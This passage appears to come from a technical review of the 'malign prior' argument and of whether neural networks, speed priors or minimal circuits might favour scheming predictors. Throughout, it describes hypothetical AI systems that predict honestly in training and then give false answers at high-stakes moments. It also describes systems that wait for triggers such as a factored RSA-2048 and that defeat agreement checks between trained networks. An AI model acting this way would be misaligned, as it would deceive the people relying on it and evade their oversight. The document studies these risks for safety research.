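Xu argues that a program which predicts correctly and then switches doesn't need extra code for the switch, because the agents decide on it themselves as a result of how their universe develops. If only one civilization in a thousand makes this choice, the penalty is about 10 bits.

Xu uses an invented programming language to illustrate how a detour through another universe could make a program shorter. In this language, one has to type every letter ten times, except inside quotation marks, but there is also a command that runs quoted text as an ordinary program. A program of 1,000 letters takes 10,000 characters when written directly and about 1,044 with the command. The shortest version of almost every program therefore uses the command, and so loses any safety features that only the new language has.

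Xu estimates that 16 bytes, or 128 bits, might be enough to specify a universe with agents in it. The example is Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by simple rules. The rules take up to 6 bytes in a suitable language, the starting pattern 8, and the instructions for reading out a cell 2. The 8 bytes are a guess. They can specify any pattern in an 8 × 8 square, but Xu gives no evidence that any of these patterns leads to intelligent life. Xu's full range is 10 to 1,000 bytes. The argument depends on the difference in length between competing programs, and 128 bits would be a very large difference, even though the whole range is small compared with the million bytes or more of data that someone might feed to the predictor.

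The agents can offset some of these bits by ignoring most possible data. Xu guesses that between one in a million and one in a billion universes use a version of the prior that favours the agents' own universe, and that one decision in a thousand is important. By concentrating on these cases, the agents can give each case between a billion and a trillion times as much weight, which offsets 30 to 40 bits. This is called the anthropic update.

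### Comparing the lengths of the two programs

*Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (Wyeth, 2025) quotes a simpler version of the comparison by LessWrong contributor Wei Dai. Dai assumed that the attackers' universe has the same laws of physics as ours but different starting conditions. The attackers have colonized it and built copies of our planet, with hidden devices that can alter crucial events. A program for the real world and a program for one of these copies then have the same three parts. The lengths in this table are invented for illustration.

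| Part of the program | Real world, in bits | Simulation, in bits |
|---|---|---|
| Laws of physics | 500 | 500 |
| Starting conditions | 100 | 110 |
| Pointer to the place where the data appear | 400 | 375 |
| Total | 1,000 | 985 |

The attackers' technology and plans add nothing to the second total, because they develop from the starting conditions. A difference of 15 bits gives prior odds of 2¹⁵ to 1, or about 33,000 to 1, in favour of the simulation. Both programs reproduce the data seen so far, so the odds stay the same until the attackers alter something.

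Dai argued only that the two totals would be nearly equal. If the second pointer were 30 bits longer, the odds would favour the real world by 33,000 to 1. Nobody can estimate these lengths to within 30 bits.

Dai also imagined that the attackers run a trillion simulations at once, but the number of simulations matters less than how easy each one is to find. If a trillion simulations each need a pointer 40 bits longer than the easiest one does, together they add only about as much weight as the easiest one has alone.

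Wyeth at first rejected the argument because the attackers' pointer also has to single out our planet, so it seemed no shorter than the direct one. Wyeth changed position because the universal prior does not treat the predictor as part of the world. Its hypotheses describe only a stream of data, which could come from inside a star or from a cloud of dust. The program for the real world therefore needs extra bits to specify that the data come from a sensor attached to a decision-maker. Attackers who want to influence decisions simulate only decision-makers, so their program can omit most of these bits.

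We already know that anything that makes predictions about our universe is part of it, so we wouldn't treat this fact as evidence of attackers. Wyeth compares treating it as evidence to an argument for God's existence in which someone who is surprised to be a thinking being instead of a rock concludes that another thinking being must have made the world.

Vanessa Kosoy made a similar diagnosis in a review of Xu's post. She proposes using hypotheses about the physical world that don't need a separate rule connecting the world to the predictor's observations. She expects malign hypotheses to remain possible but to lose their enormous advantage in length. In reply, another commenter pointed out that the attackers would still save length by concentrating on important decisions.

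Charlie Steiner set out in 2022 to show that the universal prior isn't malign, but his estimates convinced him that it is. In his version, the attackers' advantage shrinks as more people use the prior, so the first person to use it for a crucial decision is in the most danger. If there are 10¹⁸ observers like the user, the direct program needs 60 bits to single out the right one. The attackers' program needs 45 extra bits for their own universe, but they consider only observers who use the universal prior. With just one such observer, their program is 15 bits shorter than the direct one, but with 33,000, choosing among them takes 15 bits and the advantage disappears.

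### What the attackers would need

Wyeth found no obvious logical flaw in the argument but lists many conditions that it requires.

- The attackers' universe has a short description.
- Intelligent life evolves there without special instructions. If the program had to describe intelligence explicitly, it would be simpler to point directly to the predictor in our universe.
- Life evolves fairly early, because specifying a very late time may take many bits.
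- The inhabitants care a great deal about influencing other universes.
- They have enough computing power for the simulations.
- They can coordinate with other civilizations that are trying to do the same.
- Our universe is computable and preferably simple. Otherwise they would have to run far more simulations to include it.
- People in our universe can reason about the attackers, at least approximately.

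The condition about timing may be easier to meet than it looks. Xu points out that some very large numbers have short descriptions. A typical number near 10¹⁰⁰ takes about 332 bits to specify, but 10¹⁰⁰ itself takes only a few symbols. The attackers could wait for a moment with a similarly short description. The program for the real world also has to specify when to start reading the sensor.

Choosing where to write the data is harder, because the inhabitants of a simulated universe cannot observe which cells the program reads out and have to guess. They could write the same message in many places, and the argument only requires that one of these places be easier to describe than an ordinary sensor on Earth.

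Different civilizations might also push predictions in different directions and cancel each other out. But a universe whose description is 10 bits shorter than another's has about 1,000 times the weight, so a civilization in the simplest universe could determine the predictions alone. Xu adds that 100 civilizations in equally simple universes could each intervene with a probability of 1 percent. Each would then sometimes get its way, with little loss to the others. This again requires them to coordinate without contact, which Wyeth doubts they could do.

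### Agents who cannot compute the prior

In 2024 a blogger who writes as nostalgebraist raised a more basic problem. Because the universal prior is uncomputable, nobody in a computable universe can use it exactly or simulate someone who does. The agents could study people who use a computable approximation, but a practical approximation would favour programs that give answers quickly and give little weight to one that has to simulate a universe before producing its first useful bit. The agents may therefore be unable to predict the users of any prior they can influence.

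The agents would also have trouble simulating themselves. If the approximation includes their own universe, a full simulation of the approximation's user contains a slower copy of that universe, which contains a still slower one. The agents would learn from the simulation which of their bits the user would read only after it was too late to write them.

Defenders of the argument reply that the agents don't need a full simulation. One of them compared the agents to experts competing to advise a government, who can guess what will impress it without building a copy of it. The agents could likewise use general reasoning about what kinds of predictors people build and when they use them. nostalgebraist answered that in a system that refers to itself, even a small approximation error can change the behaviour completely. Nobody in the exchange had a formal model that could settle the question.

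Steiner avoids the problem by imagining a computable universe to which someone has added a device that answers questions about the universal prior. Agents elsewhere can simulate this universe up to the first use of the device, so they can find out what data the user will enter. After that they have to allow for every possible answer, which takes one extra bit for each bit of the answer. The program for the real world needs the same number of extra bits, because it can't predict the device either.

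Steiner concluded that the universal prior is malign but that this hardly matters in practice. We have no such device, and practical learning methods can't run programs that simulate whole universes. A predictor could still reason abstractly about what the agents would want, but Steiner thinks it would be hard to work out their effect on a prediction without running the simulation.

The gap between the universal prior and its approximations is also a problem for people who want to use the prior. In *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, Neth (2022) argues that two common defences of it are in tension. One is that the choice of universal machine matters less as data accumulate, and the other is that computable approximations exist. If an approximation doesn't automatically inherit the good properties of the ideal, we shouldn't assume that it inherits the malign hypotheses either.

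### Why the error bound does not rule it out

In another review of Xu's post, John Wentworth appealed to Solomonoff's bound on the total error. Agents in the prior lose weight whenever they predict wrongly, so with enough data they can't keep any influence. The bound fails if the world reacts to the predictor's output, because the process that generates the data is then no longer computable. Wentworth therefore saw malign hypotheses as a symptom of the broader problem of designing a predictor that is part of the world it predicts.

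A reply to the review pointed out that the agents can predict correctly for as long as necessary and save their false predictions for important decisions where feedback never comes, or comes only after the damage is done.

The lengths in the table above show why the bound doesn't prevent this. The program for the real world takes 1,000 bits, so the total error is at most 1,000 bits. This program starts with about 1/33,000 of the simulation's weight. If the simulation gives a false answer with near certainty, the predictor gives the true answer a probability of about 1/33,000, a loss of 15 bits, which is well within the bound. The malign hypothesis loses its weight once the true answer arrives, but in the sealed-room example the users may have acted on the false answer a year earlier.

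If the attackers don't all strike at the same moment, waiting reduces their simulations' combined weight. Suppose that at each important moment they alter events in half of the remaining simulations. Each time nothing unusual happens, the simulations lose half their weight, so 15 uneventful moments cancel a 15-bit advantage. If the attackers alter only one simulation in a thousand each time, the advantage lasts for about 10,000 important moments, but it shifts each prediction by at most 0.1 percent.

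Dai suggested that the attackers could stop simulations that have served their purpose and start new ones that match our history up to the present. This would maintain the simulations' weight only if the programs that point to the new ones could be as short as those that point to the old ones. Solomonoff's bound also limits how often the trick can succeed. Wyeth expects a user of the prior to eventually learn that the attackers aren't intervening, though fear of them might affect decisions for many years. Overall, Wyeth guesses that the universal prior isn't malign in practice.

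### Probabilities and the stakes of a decision

In *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument* (2024), David Matolcsi gives a version of the argument that doesn't need the universal prior. Humanity has to choose between fighting an alien civilization and giving in to its demands, and asks an honest, superintelligent predictor which choice the president will approve of ten years later. The predictor reasons that such moments are rare in reality but easy to simulate, so it is probably in a simulation. It also concludes that most simulators would have values closer to the aliens', so they would show it an approving president only if the humans give in. It therefore predicts that the president will approve of giving in. In this version the simulations determine the prediction because they outnumber the real case, whereas in Christiano's a single simulation is enough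 if it has a short description.

One reader objected that, without evidence about the simulators, going along with them could bring as much harm as reward. Matolcsi replied that all possible simulators would want people to hand over power to an AI that works out what the likely simulators value and then serves those values.

Matolcsi's remedy is to weigh each possibility by both its probability and how much the decision matters in it. Suppose the simulation is 33,000 times as probable as the real case, but the choice matters a billion times more in reality, where whole planets depend on it. The real case then counts about 30,000 times as much as the simulation. This helps only if one can estimate the stakes reliably. A commenter noted that calculating a decision's effects also requires a prior over possible worlds. And if a system has to learn from data what its users value, malign hypotheses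 could mislead it about that too.

A commenter under Wyeth's post said the flaw was in decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose. An agent could adopt a policy of never doing what attackers want, which would leave them no reason to simulate it. The main reply was that an agent needs a model of its situation before it can choose a policy, and that model comes from the prior. The agent may not recognize a malign hypothesis, because it may look like an ordinary belief that most available actions will have terrible results. Such a policy is also of little use in the sealed-room example, where the predictor only supplies an answer and the people who act on it don't see the hypotheses behind it.

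### Four properties the argument relies on

The argument relies on three properties of the universal prior and one property of the way people use it.

1. *Hypotheses of universal scope.* A hypothesis can describe a complete universe, including inhabitants who reason about the predictor. A prior over straight lines contains no agents, so none of its hypotheses can mislead on purpose.
2. *No charge for computation.* A program can simulate billions of years of history before it outputs its first bit and lose no weight for this. Under a speed prior, which penalizes hypotheses for the computation they need, such a program could lose to a longer one that makes the same predictions more directly.
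3. *A discount for short descriptions.* Each bit saved doubles a program's weight, which is how a 15-bit difference becomes odds of 33,000 to 1. If it took 100 bits to double the weight, the same difference would give odds of only 1.11 to 1.
4. *High-stakes predictions that feedback corrects too late.* Malign agents gain from a false prediction only if someone acts on it before learning the truth. If the users in the sealed-room example waited for the real answer before doing anything irreversible, a false prediction would cost the agents their weight and gain them very little.

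## Whether a network's posterior would contain malign hypotheses

A Bayesian posterior over the weights of a neural network has only some of the four properties on which the malign-prior argument relies.

### Simulated universes and learned agents

The advantage of short descriptions carries over to networks. A solution that takes 20 fewer bits to locate in the space of weights occupies about a million (2²⁰) times as much volume. If two solutions predict the data equally well, their posterior odds equal this ratio of volumes. A lower LLC also gives a solution an advantage, and this one grows with the amount of data. An LLC that is lower by 1 gives an advantage of about 20 bits after a million observations and 30 bits after a billion. A malign hypothesis's lead, which is fixed under the universal prior, can therefore grow as a network trains.

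Late feedback is an even greater problem for networks. Their weights usually stay fixed after training, so false predictions can no longer reduce a malign solution's influence.

A network's computation, however, is limited. A network with 100 billion weights performs roughly 200 billion arithmetic operations for each word it processes. A single step of Conway's Game of Life on a grid of a million by a million cells takes at least a trillion operations, and the evolution of intelligent life would take a vast number of steps. A network therefore can't simulate a universe until agents appear in it.

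A malign hypothesis might not have to simulate the aliens who would exploit it. In *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them*, Jessica Taylor points out that a hypothesis can reason abstractly about the chance that aliens have built a copy of the Earth, and that such reasoning can be short and fast. A reader asked how this hypothesis would know what the aliens want it to predict without simulating them. Vanessa Kosoy still thinks neural networks are vulnerable. In her review of *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, she argues that the attack needs only a preference for simple explanations, hypotheses about the learner's own observations, and enough reasoning power to work out who might be simulating the learner.

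The other threat, which doesn't involve other universes, is that training could produce a predictor with a goal of its own, which predicts well only because that serves the goal. AI safety researchers call such a learned system a mesa-optimizer. It has to fit within the network's limits on computation, but so does every other predictor the network could implement.

Xu notes that Paul Christiano applies roughly the same argument to the prior that neural networks implicitly use. Christiano argues that random programs, or random weights, are a poor starting point for prediction, and that an intelligent agent can arrive at a better prior by thinking about what kinds of worlds are likely. If describing the agent takes fewer bits than its better guesses save on the data, the posterior favours predicting by way of the agent.

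For example, suppose it takes a million bits to locate weights that carry out general reasoning, and that this reasoning lowers the loss by 0.00001 bits per word. Over a trillion words of training text, this saves 10 million bits, so the posterior favours networks that reason. But an honest predictor could use the same reasoning. The malign version has an advantage only if weights with its goal take up more volume than weights for the honest one, which counting arguments about scheming are meant to show.

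### What a bound on total error allows

Two readers debated this second threat in the comments under *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*. One defended bounded induction in the form that Bushnaq's proof sketch uses. The other replied that its time limit usually excludes our universe as a hypothesis, because it takes so much computation to simulate. The winning program would then be whatever a search through a huge number of programs happened to find, and it might have goals. The defender answered that the learner's total error exceeds that of any efficient predictor by at most the length of that predictor's program.

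They also disagreed about whether an agent would win in the first place. The defender argued that the shortest way to write a particular predictor is almost never a general reasoner that works out the predictor and runs it. The critic thought a description of a moderately complex world could easily be longer than a description of a reasoner.

The critic mainly objected that the bound limits only the total error. A program with goals can predict well enough on average to stay far below the bound, and save its false predictions for when they help it most. It can also make false predictions about actions that people are then unlikely to take, so nobody finds out. The critic offered to pay perhaps $400 for a post explaining why the bound rules out such programs. The defender restated the bound, which the critic had never disputed.

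A small calculation shows that both of them were right about the mathematics. Suppose a malign hypothesis is 20 bits shorter than the honest one, so it starts with odds of about a million to 1 in its favor. The two agree until the malign hypothesis starts to give false answers, each time assigning the truth a probability of 1/1,024. The honest hypothesis always assigns the truth a probability close to 1, so each false answer reduces the malign hypothesis's lead by 10 bits.

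| False answer | Odds for the malign hypothesis beforehand | Probability the learner gives the truth | Learner's loss, in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,048,576 to 1 | 1/1,023 | 10.0 |
| 2 | 1,024 to 1 | 1/512 | 9.0 |
| 3 | 1 to 1 | 1/2 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 1 to 1,024 | 0.999 | 0.001 |

The malign hypothesis can mislead the learner twice before it loses its lead. The learner's total loss stays within the 20-bit bound, however many false answers follow, but the bound doesn't prevent harm if the first two answers decide something irreversible. The malign hypothesis could also lose its whole lead on a single question by giving the truth a probability of about one in a million. If nobody ever learns the true answer to a question, a false answer doesn't reduce its lead.

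The known bounds for networks leave much more room for such errors. For a 1,000-bit program, one term in Bushnaq's bound for transformers was about 40 million bits, which is enough for four million errors of 10 bits each. This is an upper limit, not a forecast, but it is too high to provide much protection.

A bound on prediction error also covers only harm that comes through the predictions. Abram Demski's 2021 post *Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus* lists dangerous hardware manipulation as a separate concern. A model might, for example, exploit a security hole in the computer that runs it. The defender of bounded induction conceded that real programs could try something like this.

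### A learner that asks for help

A learner's honest hypotheses can protect it better if it doesn't always act on its most probable hypothesis. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) describes a learner that imitates a human demonstrator and asks for help when its leading hypotheses disagree.

1. It ranks its models of the demonstrator by posterior weight. It keeps a model if its weight is at least a small fraction α of the combined weight of that model and all those ranked above it.
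2. For each possible action, it finds the lowest probability that any of the kept models gives to that action.
3. It takes each action with that lowest probability. With the probability left over, it asks the demonstrator to choose.

If one kept model gives two actions probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and another gives them 0.6 and 0.4, the learner takes the first action with probability 0.6, takes the second with probability 0.1, and asks for help with probability 0.3.

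With α set to one in ten million, this learner would keep both hypotheses from the table. When the malign hypothesis gives a false answer, the two disagree almost completely, so the learner asks the demonstrator with a probability of 1,023/1,024 and otherwise gives the true answer on its own. Each answer from the demonstrator lowers the malign hypothesis's weight by 10 bits. After five of them, its weight is too low for the learner to keep it, and its false answers have caused no harm.

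The guarantee requires that the true model of the demonstrator is among the learner's hypotheses, with some prior weight w. Cohen and colleagues prove that the learner then keeps the true model at every step with a probability of at least 1 − α/w. They also prove that the learner asks less and less often. If q is the probability of asking at a given step, the expected sum of q³ over all steps is at most

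(number of actions) × (24/w + 12) / α³

This limit is extremely loose. In a simulation, the learner imitated an employee who chooses restaurants for three fussy clients, using about half a million models and α = 10⁻¹⁴. In 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, it asked for help an average of 487 times per run, and no client left. If all the models start with equal weight, the formula gives a limit of about 10⁵⁰.

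Cohen presented the result in the post *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*. The inner alignment problem is the risk that a trained system pursues a different goal from the one its developers trained it for. In the comments, Christiano described a case in which the learner has to ask very often. Suppose there are 1,000 equally probable hypotheses and 1,000 dangerous decisions, and at each decision exactly one hypothesis disagrees with the rest. That hypothesis is usually wrong, but at one unknown decision it is the only honest one, and following the other 999 would cause a catastrophe. The learner can't tell which decision this is, so it has to ask every time. In such cases the number of questions grows like 1/w, whereas an ordinary Bayesian learner's total error grows only like the logarithm of 1/w.

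Kosoy replied with a version for two possible answers and hypotheses that always give a definite answer. The learner assumes that all malign hypotheses together have a prior weight of at most ε and that the true one has at least δ. It answers on its own only if the hypotheses on one side outweigh those on the other by more than ε, or if all the remaining ones agree. Early on, it asks only when the two sides are nearly balanced, so each reply removes about half of the remaining weight. Later, each reply removes at least one hypothesis. The number of questions is roughly

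log(1/ε) + ε/δ

With ε = 1/1,000 and δ = 1/100,000, that is about 110 questions. But if the malign hypotheses together have a million times the weight of the true one, as in the 20-bit example, the learner may need about a million questions.

Christiano accepted the calculation but thought the ratio ε/δ could well be 2¹⁰⁰ or more. Cohen was more optimistic, expecting ordinary data to eliminate most wrong hypotheses quickly and leave mainly the malign ones. Because some moments are especially good for a false prediction, many of the malign hypotheses would probably make theirs at the same moment, and a single reply from the demonstrator would eliminate them together.

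Evan Hubinger objected that this protection depends on keeping many hypotheses and their weights, while gradient descent trains one network. Cohen agreed that neural networks lack the error bounds his method relies on, and suggested switching to learning algorithms that have them. Hubinger doubted that developers would give up gradient descent, because searching near the network's current weights takes much less compute than anything close to Bayesian updating. Bushnaq's later bound partly addresses the lack of error bounds, but it applies only to an exact Bayesian learner that keeps updating.

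Kosoy suggested training several networks from different random starting points and checking whether they agree. Hubinger replied that networks trained in the same way tend to be highly correlated. Even independent samples would not be enough, as the 20-bit example shows. If the posterior odds favour the malign solution by a million to 1, ten networks drawn from the posterior will include an honest one only about once in 100,000 attempts. Otherwise all ten are malign and agree, so the check gives no warning. Cohen's learner avoids this problem because it searches for every hypothesis above a threshold, however small its share of the posterior.

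Kosoy also proposed training a network on a wide range of artificial worlds, rewarding it for accurate predictions and giving it nothing when it asks for help. If the real world resembled a draw from the same collection, the network could not tell when training had ended. Hubinger answered that competitive systems need real text, which contains clues about the date and the state of the world. A malign system could wait for a report that someone had factored RSA-2048, a large number used as a challenge in cryptography. The developers couldn't test its response in advance because they don't know the factors.

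### Solutions that λ cannot separate

None of these proposals uses the learning coefficient to find the honest solution, and it would be poorly suited to that. The excess loss is an average over the training distribution, so an honest function and a malign one that differ only outside that distribution have the same excess loss. If that loss is zero, the weights that compute either function belong to the same set of optimal parameters. The global λ is a single number for this whole set, so it can't distinguish the two functions.

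The LLCs at two particular solutions may still differ, but the difference can favour either one. Consider a model with one parameter w between 0 and 1, a uniform prior, and an excess loss of

w⁴ × (1 − w)²

Both w = 0 and w = 1 fit the training data perfectly. The loss rises like w⁴ near w = 0, so the LLC there is 1/4, and like (1 − w)² near w = 1, where the LLC is 1/2. The posterior puts about 33 times as much probability near 0 as near 1 after a million observations, and about 1,000 times as much after a trillion.

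Now suppose that w is also the model's answer to a question that never comes up in training. The training data, the LLCs and the posterior are the same whether the right answer is 0 or 1. The learner therefore becomes more and more confident in the solution that answers 0, even if the right answer is 1. Any general rule that the honest solution has the lower LLC would need a further assumption about how networks compute their answers on familiar and unfamiliar inputs.

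The same problem arises for policies. In the mouse experiment by Elliott and colleagues, the cheese was often outside the corner, so regret separated the policy of going to the corner from the policy of going to the cheese. If the cheese had always been in the corner, both policies would have had zero regret, and only their LLCs on that training distribution could have favoured one over the other. The policy that ignores the cheese might well have the lower LLC.

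Weights that have no effect during training add nothing to λ, like the weights in Bushnaq's animal classifier that affected only indoor pictures. Suppose b is such a weight, with a uniform prior between −10 and 10, and the network behaves safely only when b is between −0.1 and 0.1. The chance of safe behaviour then stays at 1 percent, however much data the learner sees. But if an elaborate sabotage routine needs 100 such weights, each within its own 1 percent range, the chance of getting it is 10⁻²⁰⁰.

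This makes a separate sabotage routine very unlikely to appear by chance. Like Xu's simulated agents, a goal-directed predictor does not face this penalty, because it can use the same reasoning to predict well in training and to decide when to stop doing so. Bushnaq's cost C, which requires two networks to agree on every possible input, does assign separate values to the honest and malign solutions, but it doesn't guarantee that the honest one has the lower value either.

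### Networks without weight sharing

Taylor reports Christiano's view that neural networks without weight sharing are probably benign. A network shares weights if it uses the same ones in several places or at several steps. Without sharing, every step of the computation needs its own weights with suitable values, so the prior over weights penalizes computation severely, even without an explicit penalty.

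The Game of Life shows the size of this effect. Simulating a grid of 1,000 by 1,000 cells for 1,000 steps takes a billion cell updates, all by the same rule. If each copy of the rule contains just one weight that has to be right, each of those weights typically adds ½ to λ, a penalty of about 10 bits after a million observations.

| How the network reuses the rule | Copies of the rule | Cost in bits |
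|---|---|---|
| At every cell and every step | 1 | 10 |
| At every cell, with new weights for each step | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Not at all | 1 billion | 10 billion |

A simulated universe is a simple hypothesis only if one short rule can run everywhere and for a long time. Without weight sharing, any direct predictor that needs fewer steps is simpler. The middle row describes a standard convolutional network, which applies the same weights across an image but has different weights in each layer. Taylor says that large enough convolutional networks have the same problem as Solomonoff induction, because they can simulate systems such as the Game of Life.

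Christiano's suggestion is an informal argument, and it is strongest against hypotheses that simulate universes. A goal-directed predictor that plans by repeating the same operations many times would also be penalized more, but one that needs only a short computation might not be.

It also excludes most of the networks that people use. Transformers apply the same weights at every position in a text and reuse them for each new word they generate, and recurrent networks reuse their weights at every step. Bushnaq needed this kind of reuse to make a network behave like a universal machine, so the architectures that could have Solomonoff's guarantees also lack this protection.

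## Speed priors and smallest circuits

Weight sharing lets a network carry out a long computation with few parameters, so some researchers have looked for priors that penalize computation directly. The effects of such a prior depend on how quickly the penalty grows with the amount of computation.

### Three ways to charge for computation

Leonid Levin's measure adds the length of a program in bits to the base-2 logarithm of its running time. Doubling the running time therefore raises the measure by one, as does adding one bit to the program. One attraction of the measure, as Allender, Buhrman and colleagues (2005) explain in *Power from Random Strings*, is that a search that tries candidate solutions in increasing order of this measure is nearly as fast as the fastest method for the problem.

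Schmidhuber (2002) introduced the first speed prior in *The Speed Prior*. It is based on the postulate that all data that take more than t steps to compute should together have a prior probability of at most about 1/t. *The New AI* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes the prior as a procedure that writes a random program while running it.

1. Start with a time allowance of one step.
2. Whenever the program has used up its allowance, toss a coin. Heads doubles the allowance, and tails ends the run.
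3. Whenever the machine needs a new bit of program, choose it by another coin toss and halve the allowance.

The prior probability of a string is the probability that the output begins with it. For each program bit, two tosses must come out right, one to get the correct bit and one to restore the halved allowance. A program of length ℓ that runs for t steps therefore contributes about 2^(−2ℓ)/t, as Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016) prove in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*. They also propose a variant that follows Levin's measure and weights the program by 2^(−ℓ)/t.

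Circuit size penalizes long computations much more heavily. A Boolean circuit connects AND, OR and NOT gates without loops, and its size is the number of gates. Each gate acts only once per input, so a circuit needs a new copy of the gates for a step each time that step is repeated.

Suppose a 200-bit program repeats a one-step loop 2²⁰ (about a million) times. Levin's measure adds 20 bits for the running time. If we unroll the loop into a circuit, we need about a million copies of the step, although a smaller circuit might compute the same function. The table compares this program with a 208-bit program that gets the same result in 2¹⁰ steps.

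| Measure | 200 bits, 2²⁰ steps | 208 bits, 2¹⁰ steps | Cheaper program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length alone, in bits | 200 | 208 | the slower |
| Levin's measure, in bits | 220 | 218 | the faster |
| Schmidhuber's speed prior, in bits | 420 | 426 | the slower |
| Copies of the loop in an unrolled circuit | 1,048,576 | 1,024 | the faster |

Despite its name, Schmidhuber's speed prior penalizes running time less, relative to program length, than Levin's measure does. Under the speed prior, one more bit of program length carries the same penalty as quadrupling the running time. Circuit size is closer to a measure that adds the running time itself to the program's length, and Allender and colleagues show that this measure and circuit size are polynomially related.

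Levin's measure penalizes running time only logarithmically, so it does little to discourage simulated universes. The penalty adds 332 bits for a simulation that runs for 10¹⁰⁰ steps and 40 bits for a direct predictor that needs 10¹² steps. The predictor therefore scores better only if its program is less than 292 bits longer than the simulation's. Any predictor that has to store a large amount of knowledge about the world would exceed that limit. An unrolled circuit for the simulation, by contrast, would need 10¹⁰⁰ copies of its basic step, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe.

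The time penalty also changes how fast a learner's errors add up. If a program of length ℓ produces the first n symbols of a sequence in n² steps, dominance limits the total loss under Levin's version of the prior to ℓ + 2 log₂ n bits. After a million symbols, the second term is about 40 bits. It grows with log n, as the λ term does in singular learning theory, but its coefficient depends on the program's running time. If an equally long program takes only n steps, the odds favouring it over the slower program reach a million to one after a million symbols. Filan and colleagues prove more generally that programs much slower than the fastest known one lose all influence in the limit.

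Both speed priors are computable, unlike the universal prior, but neither is computable in polynomial time. Another option is to set a fixed time limit and not penalize running time below it. In *Complexity-Theoretic Universal Inductive Inference*, Hirahara and Nanashima (2025) study sequences that a program of s bits can generate within t steps, using random bits. They show that if a fast algorithm can approximate the length of the shortest program that produces a given string within a time limit, then a fast algorithm can also learn to predict all such sequences. The number of observations needed grows in proportion to s but does not depend on t.

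### Christiano's question about minimal circuits

Scheming means behaving well in training to gain power later for goals the developers did not intend. A scheming model has to do everything an honest model does and also decide whether to keep pretending. This takes extra computation, so a prior that penalises computation strongly enough might favour the honest model.

In the 2018 post *Open question*, Paul Christiano asked whether the smallest Boolean circuit that solves a problem could contain an agent that solves it only because doing so serves some other goal. He attributed the malign hypotheses in Solomonoff induction to the lack of any penalty for computation, and suspected that such agents would not appear if one selected only for efficiency.

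His main reason was that an agent has to answer the question "Should I predict well?" before it predicts. If the answer in training is always yes, replacing this part of the circuit with a fixed "yes" gives a smaller circuit that can never decide to predict badly.

This is hard to turn into a proof because the agent's reasoning about its goals may be mixed up with the rest of its computation. In an extreme case, the circuit might be encrypted so well that no efficient procedure could find the part to remove. A smaller circuit could still exist, but a proof could not rely on an efficient way to build it.

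One reader replied with a possible counterexample. Suppose a circuit has to predict what a person would say after thinking for n steps, where n can be any number up to some maximum. The obvious circuit simulates every step and uses extra gates to pick out the answer after step n. A smaller circuit leaves out those gates and always gives the answer after the last step. It still predicts correctly in training if the simulated person never uses the extra steps to change an answer on an input that might come up there. The simulated person could still change the answers on other inputs.

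### Hubinger's argument that minimal circuits can be deceptive

In 2019 Evan Hubinger argued in *Are minimal circuits deceptive?* that penalizing circuit size is not enough to rule out deceptive policies. He calls a policy deceptive if it behaves harmfully on at least one input. His argument is about tasks so varied that the smallest circuit has to learn how to do them.

1. Take a collection of tasks such as "classify this image according to these training examples". Assume that the smallest circuit with a given average score on the whole collection first searches for a good policy and then runs it.
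2. Assume that on at least one of the tasks this search finds a deceptive policy.
3. Combine the tasks into one large task. Each run begins by drawing one of the original tasks at random and then stays within it, with the same actions and rewards as before.
4. The expected score on the combined task equals the average score on the original ones. A circuit therefore reaches the required score on one exactly when it reaches it on the other, and the smallest circuit is the same.
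5. This circuit is deceptive on the task from step 2, so the smallest circuit for the combined task is deceptive.

Whether the first assumption holds depends on the number of tasks. Suppose a learning algorithm takes 10 million gates and a ready-made policy for a single task takes 100,000. For fewer than 100 tasks, building in all the policies takes fewer gates than the learning algorithm. For 1,000 tasks, the policies would take 100 million gates, ten times as many as the learning algorithm.

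The second assumption is plausible because a small, fast search need not look for small, fast policies. If it looked for policies with short programs instead, the malign-prior argument would apply to whatever it found. Hubinger leaves open whether one could design a penalty that also makes the inner search look for small circuits.

A commenter pointed out that the proof would work equally well with any other property of a policy in place of "deceptive", so its conclusion depends entirely on the two assumptions. Another commenter doubted the first assumption. Small circuits might be honest because they contain no unnecessary computation, but a search is also unnecessary if the circuit can contain its result. The circuit could identify the task and apply a good rule of thumb for it. Hubinger replied that this would make the circuit too large if there were enough tasks, as in minimizing many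 different convex functions, where he would expect something like gradient descent to be the most efficient method.

The argument therefore shows that penalizing circuit size doesn't guarantee honesty, but it doesn't show that deceptive circuits are common. Hubinger adds that the argument doesn't apply directly to real machine learning systems.

### Combining speed with simplicity

According to a later argument, from 2022, a prior that penalises both running time and description length would favour honest models. The argument compares three simplified designs for a model that plans towards a goal.

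| Design | What it stores | What it works out on every run |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | A goal that fits the training objective | How to achieve that goal |
| Slow schemer | A very simple goal of its own | That it should behave well for now, what training rewards, and how to achieve that |
| Fast schemer | Both goals and a test for the end of training | Whether training has ended, and how to achieve the goal that applies |

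The fast schemer is slightly longer and slightly slower than the honest model, so any such prior favors the honest model. The slow schemer is shorter than the honest model if the training objective is complicated, but it has to work out that objective again on every run. Whether the prior favors the slow schemer or the honest model depends on how heavily it penalizes computation relative to length.

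A logarithmic penalty on running time is far too weak for this purpose. Suppose that storing the training objective takes 10,000 bits, while storing the schemer's own goal and the code that links it to good behaviour takes 200. The slow schemer's description is then 9,800 bits shorter than the honest model's. Under Levin's measure, the schemer would lose this advantage only if it ran 2^9,800 times as long as the honest model. If the prior instead added a one-bit penalty for every 1,000 operations, 9.8 million extra operations would cancel the advantage. That is about 0.005 percent of the operations a network with 100 billion weights performs to process one word.

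Critics doubted that a planner can be separated from its goals this way. A real system's goals might consist of many habits spread throughout the network, so changing them would mean changing much of the planner. Others objected that a capable planner has to work out what its surroundings reward anyway, so the slow schemer's extra work might be close to nothing. The author answered that an honest model could use the same ability without first working out what to use it for.

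The argument also leaves out other ways training can go wrong. A model that learns to make diamonds look safe on camera may later fool the camera without its goal having changed. A network trained step by step might acquire a schemer's goals early and keep them, even if the prior favours an honest solution.

### When speed matters too much

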